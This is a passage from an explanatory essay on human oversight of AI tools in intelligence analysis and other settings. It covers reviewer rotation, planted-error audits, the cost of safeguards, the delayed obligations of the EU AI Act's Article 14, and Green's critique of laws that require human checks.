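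If a draft says that a tanker's transponder is working, a checking model may accept this without looking at the maintenance record. The agency would probably do better to give the checker the original records and have it test each important claim separately. Liu and Gao studied isolated pieces of code, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for intelligence reports. People also have to deal with the checker's false alarms, as in Shin's radiology test.

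### Separate staff, rotation and manual practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. An analyst judged by how many reports she produces has a reason to overlook mistakes in them. A separate reviewer doesn't have that conflict, but she knows less about the case. If she only approves drafts, her job is also dull and her skills fade, as Bainbridge described in control room operators.

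Rotation could help with both problems. Analysts would take turns as reviewers and alternate between doing a task with the tool and doing it by hand. Mitchell and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. The gauge experiments give it some indirect support, because people monitored a computer better when its reliability varied. Rotating reviewers also takes time, because each new reviewer has to catch up on the cases.

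Manual practice can take fairly little extra time. In the earlier example, a summary took 15 minutes by hand and eight with the tool, counting review and rework. Doing ten of the month's 100 summaries by hand would therefore add 70 minutes. If the desk chose those ten at random, it could also compare accuracy and time with and without the tool. Nobody knows how much practice is enough to keep an analyst's skills.

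The time spent on safeguards adds up when a desk uses several together. The tool in that example saves the analyst 400 minutes a month after upkeep. The amounts of time below are assumptions for a modest set of safeguards.

| Safeguard | Amount per month | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | 10 important cases, 10 minutes each | 100 |
| Planted errors | 5, at 10 minutes each to write, log and remove | 50 |
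| Random audit | 10 finished summaries, 12 minutes each | 120 |
| Manual practice | 10 summaries by hand | 70 |
| Total | | 340 |

The safeguards take up 340 of the 400 minutes the tool saves each month. They are still worthwhile if they prevent one error a month that would have taken longer than that to sort out. But the manager who bought the tool will see most of the saving disappear, and she may never learn which errors the safeguards prevented.

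### Rules for analysts

The National Intelligence University researcher whose June 2026 essay described analysts as arbiters of "synthetic cognition" also made five recommendations for American intelligence agencies:

- Analysts should show which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured methods, so that human thinking stays central.
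- They should use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all reach the same conclusion.
- They should train analysts to understand AI's limits and evaluate its output critically.
- They should keep audit logs, validate AI-derived judgements and study the cases in which these led to mistakes.

The essay reports no tests of these measures. Labelling might have helped with the Chinese ship, because the officers planning the boarding would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Labels will become less useful once nearly every report has one. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Reviews of past mistakes may be the most valuable of the five measures, since they could show whether the other four work.

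The evidence for AI literacy training is mixed. The 2010 review of automation bias found that training did not prevent it, but teaching at West Point may have helped cadets resist wrong advice.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already covers many of these problems for American analysts. It requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. In the vacuum pump example, the manifest is the source, and the chatbot's suggestion about enrichment is a judgement that someone still has to test. An analyst's own confidence is likewise separate from a classifier's score of 87%.

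However, a language model can easily write a paragraph on sources, list three alternatives and add "moderate confidence", so a supervisor who wants to know whether the analyst met the standards has to question her, for example about why she ruled out a faulty transponder.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses.

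An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, two people comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph can easily make the same mistake, as the Williams case showed.

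Article 14 does not apply to high-risk systems yet. These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in employment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

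The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. The Act originally required providers and the organisations that use AI to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires these organisations and providers to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Lawmakers justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.

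The Act will help some analysts more than others. It should cover much of the software that radiologists use, because that software often counts as a medical device. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it won't cover a tool built only for an intelligence agency's tanker desk.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as the gauge and flight experiments suggested. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a software company can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but it can't stop a hospital from giving them too little time per scan.

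Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a system has a stop button, but would need something like planted errors to find out whether the staff would notice when to press it.

### Can human oversight excuse a bad tool?

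Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on such rules at all. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably do the required checking. He argues that requiring a human check can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to use. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result.

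The Israeli officers' account of the Lavender targeting system, which the army disputes, is an extreme example. If the account is accurate, a person approved each target, but a 20-second check that the target was a man could not have caught most of the system's errors.

Green wants a government agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, before using it for important decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an untrustworthy tool acceptable. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms or leave decisions entirely to them.

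Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and agree that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, but they want to design the overseer's job better. They argue that tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, because it chooses its own steps, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. They say companies now tell users to check the output but give them almost no way to do it well.

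The experiments with forcing steps and highlighted routes both show that design can reduce over-reliance. But people with a forcing step still followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. Even the lower rate would be alarming for a tool that selects ships to board.

Green would keep the tool out of use until the agency has evidence that oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues also want that evidence, but they urge developers and employers to adopt their measures now, even though many are untested on agents. Their approach seems reasonable for a tool that drafts routine summaries, where mistakes do little harm and an audit can find them. Green's is safer when a single error could lead to an armed boarding.

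His standard is also practical. The Swedish screening trial tested radiologists and software together, and its results are public. An intelligence agency couldn't publish as much, but it could give its analysts a few hundred old cases with known errors and show the results to an inspector general or a cleared legislative committee. It should also test analysts who work without the tool, because a poorly supervised tool may still do better than overworked analysts without one.
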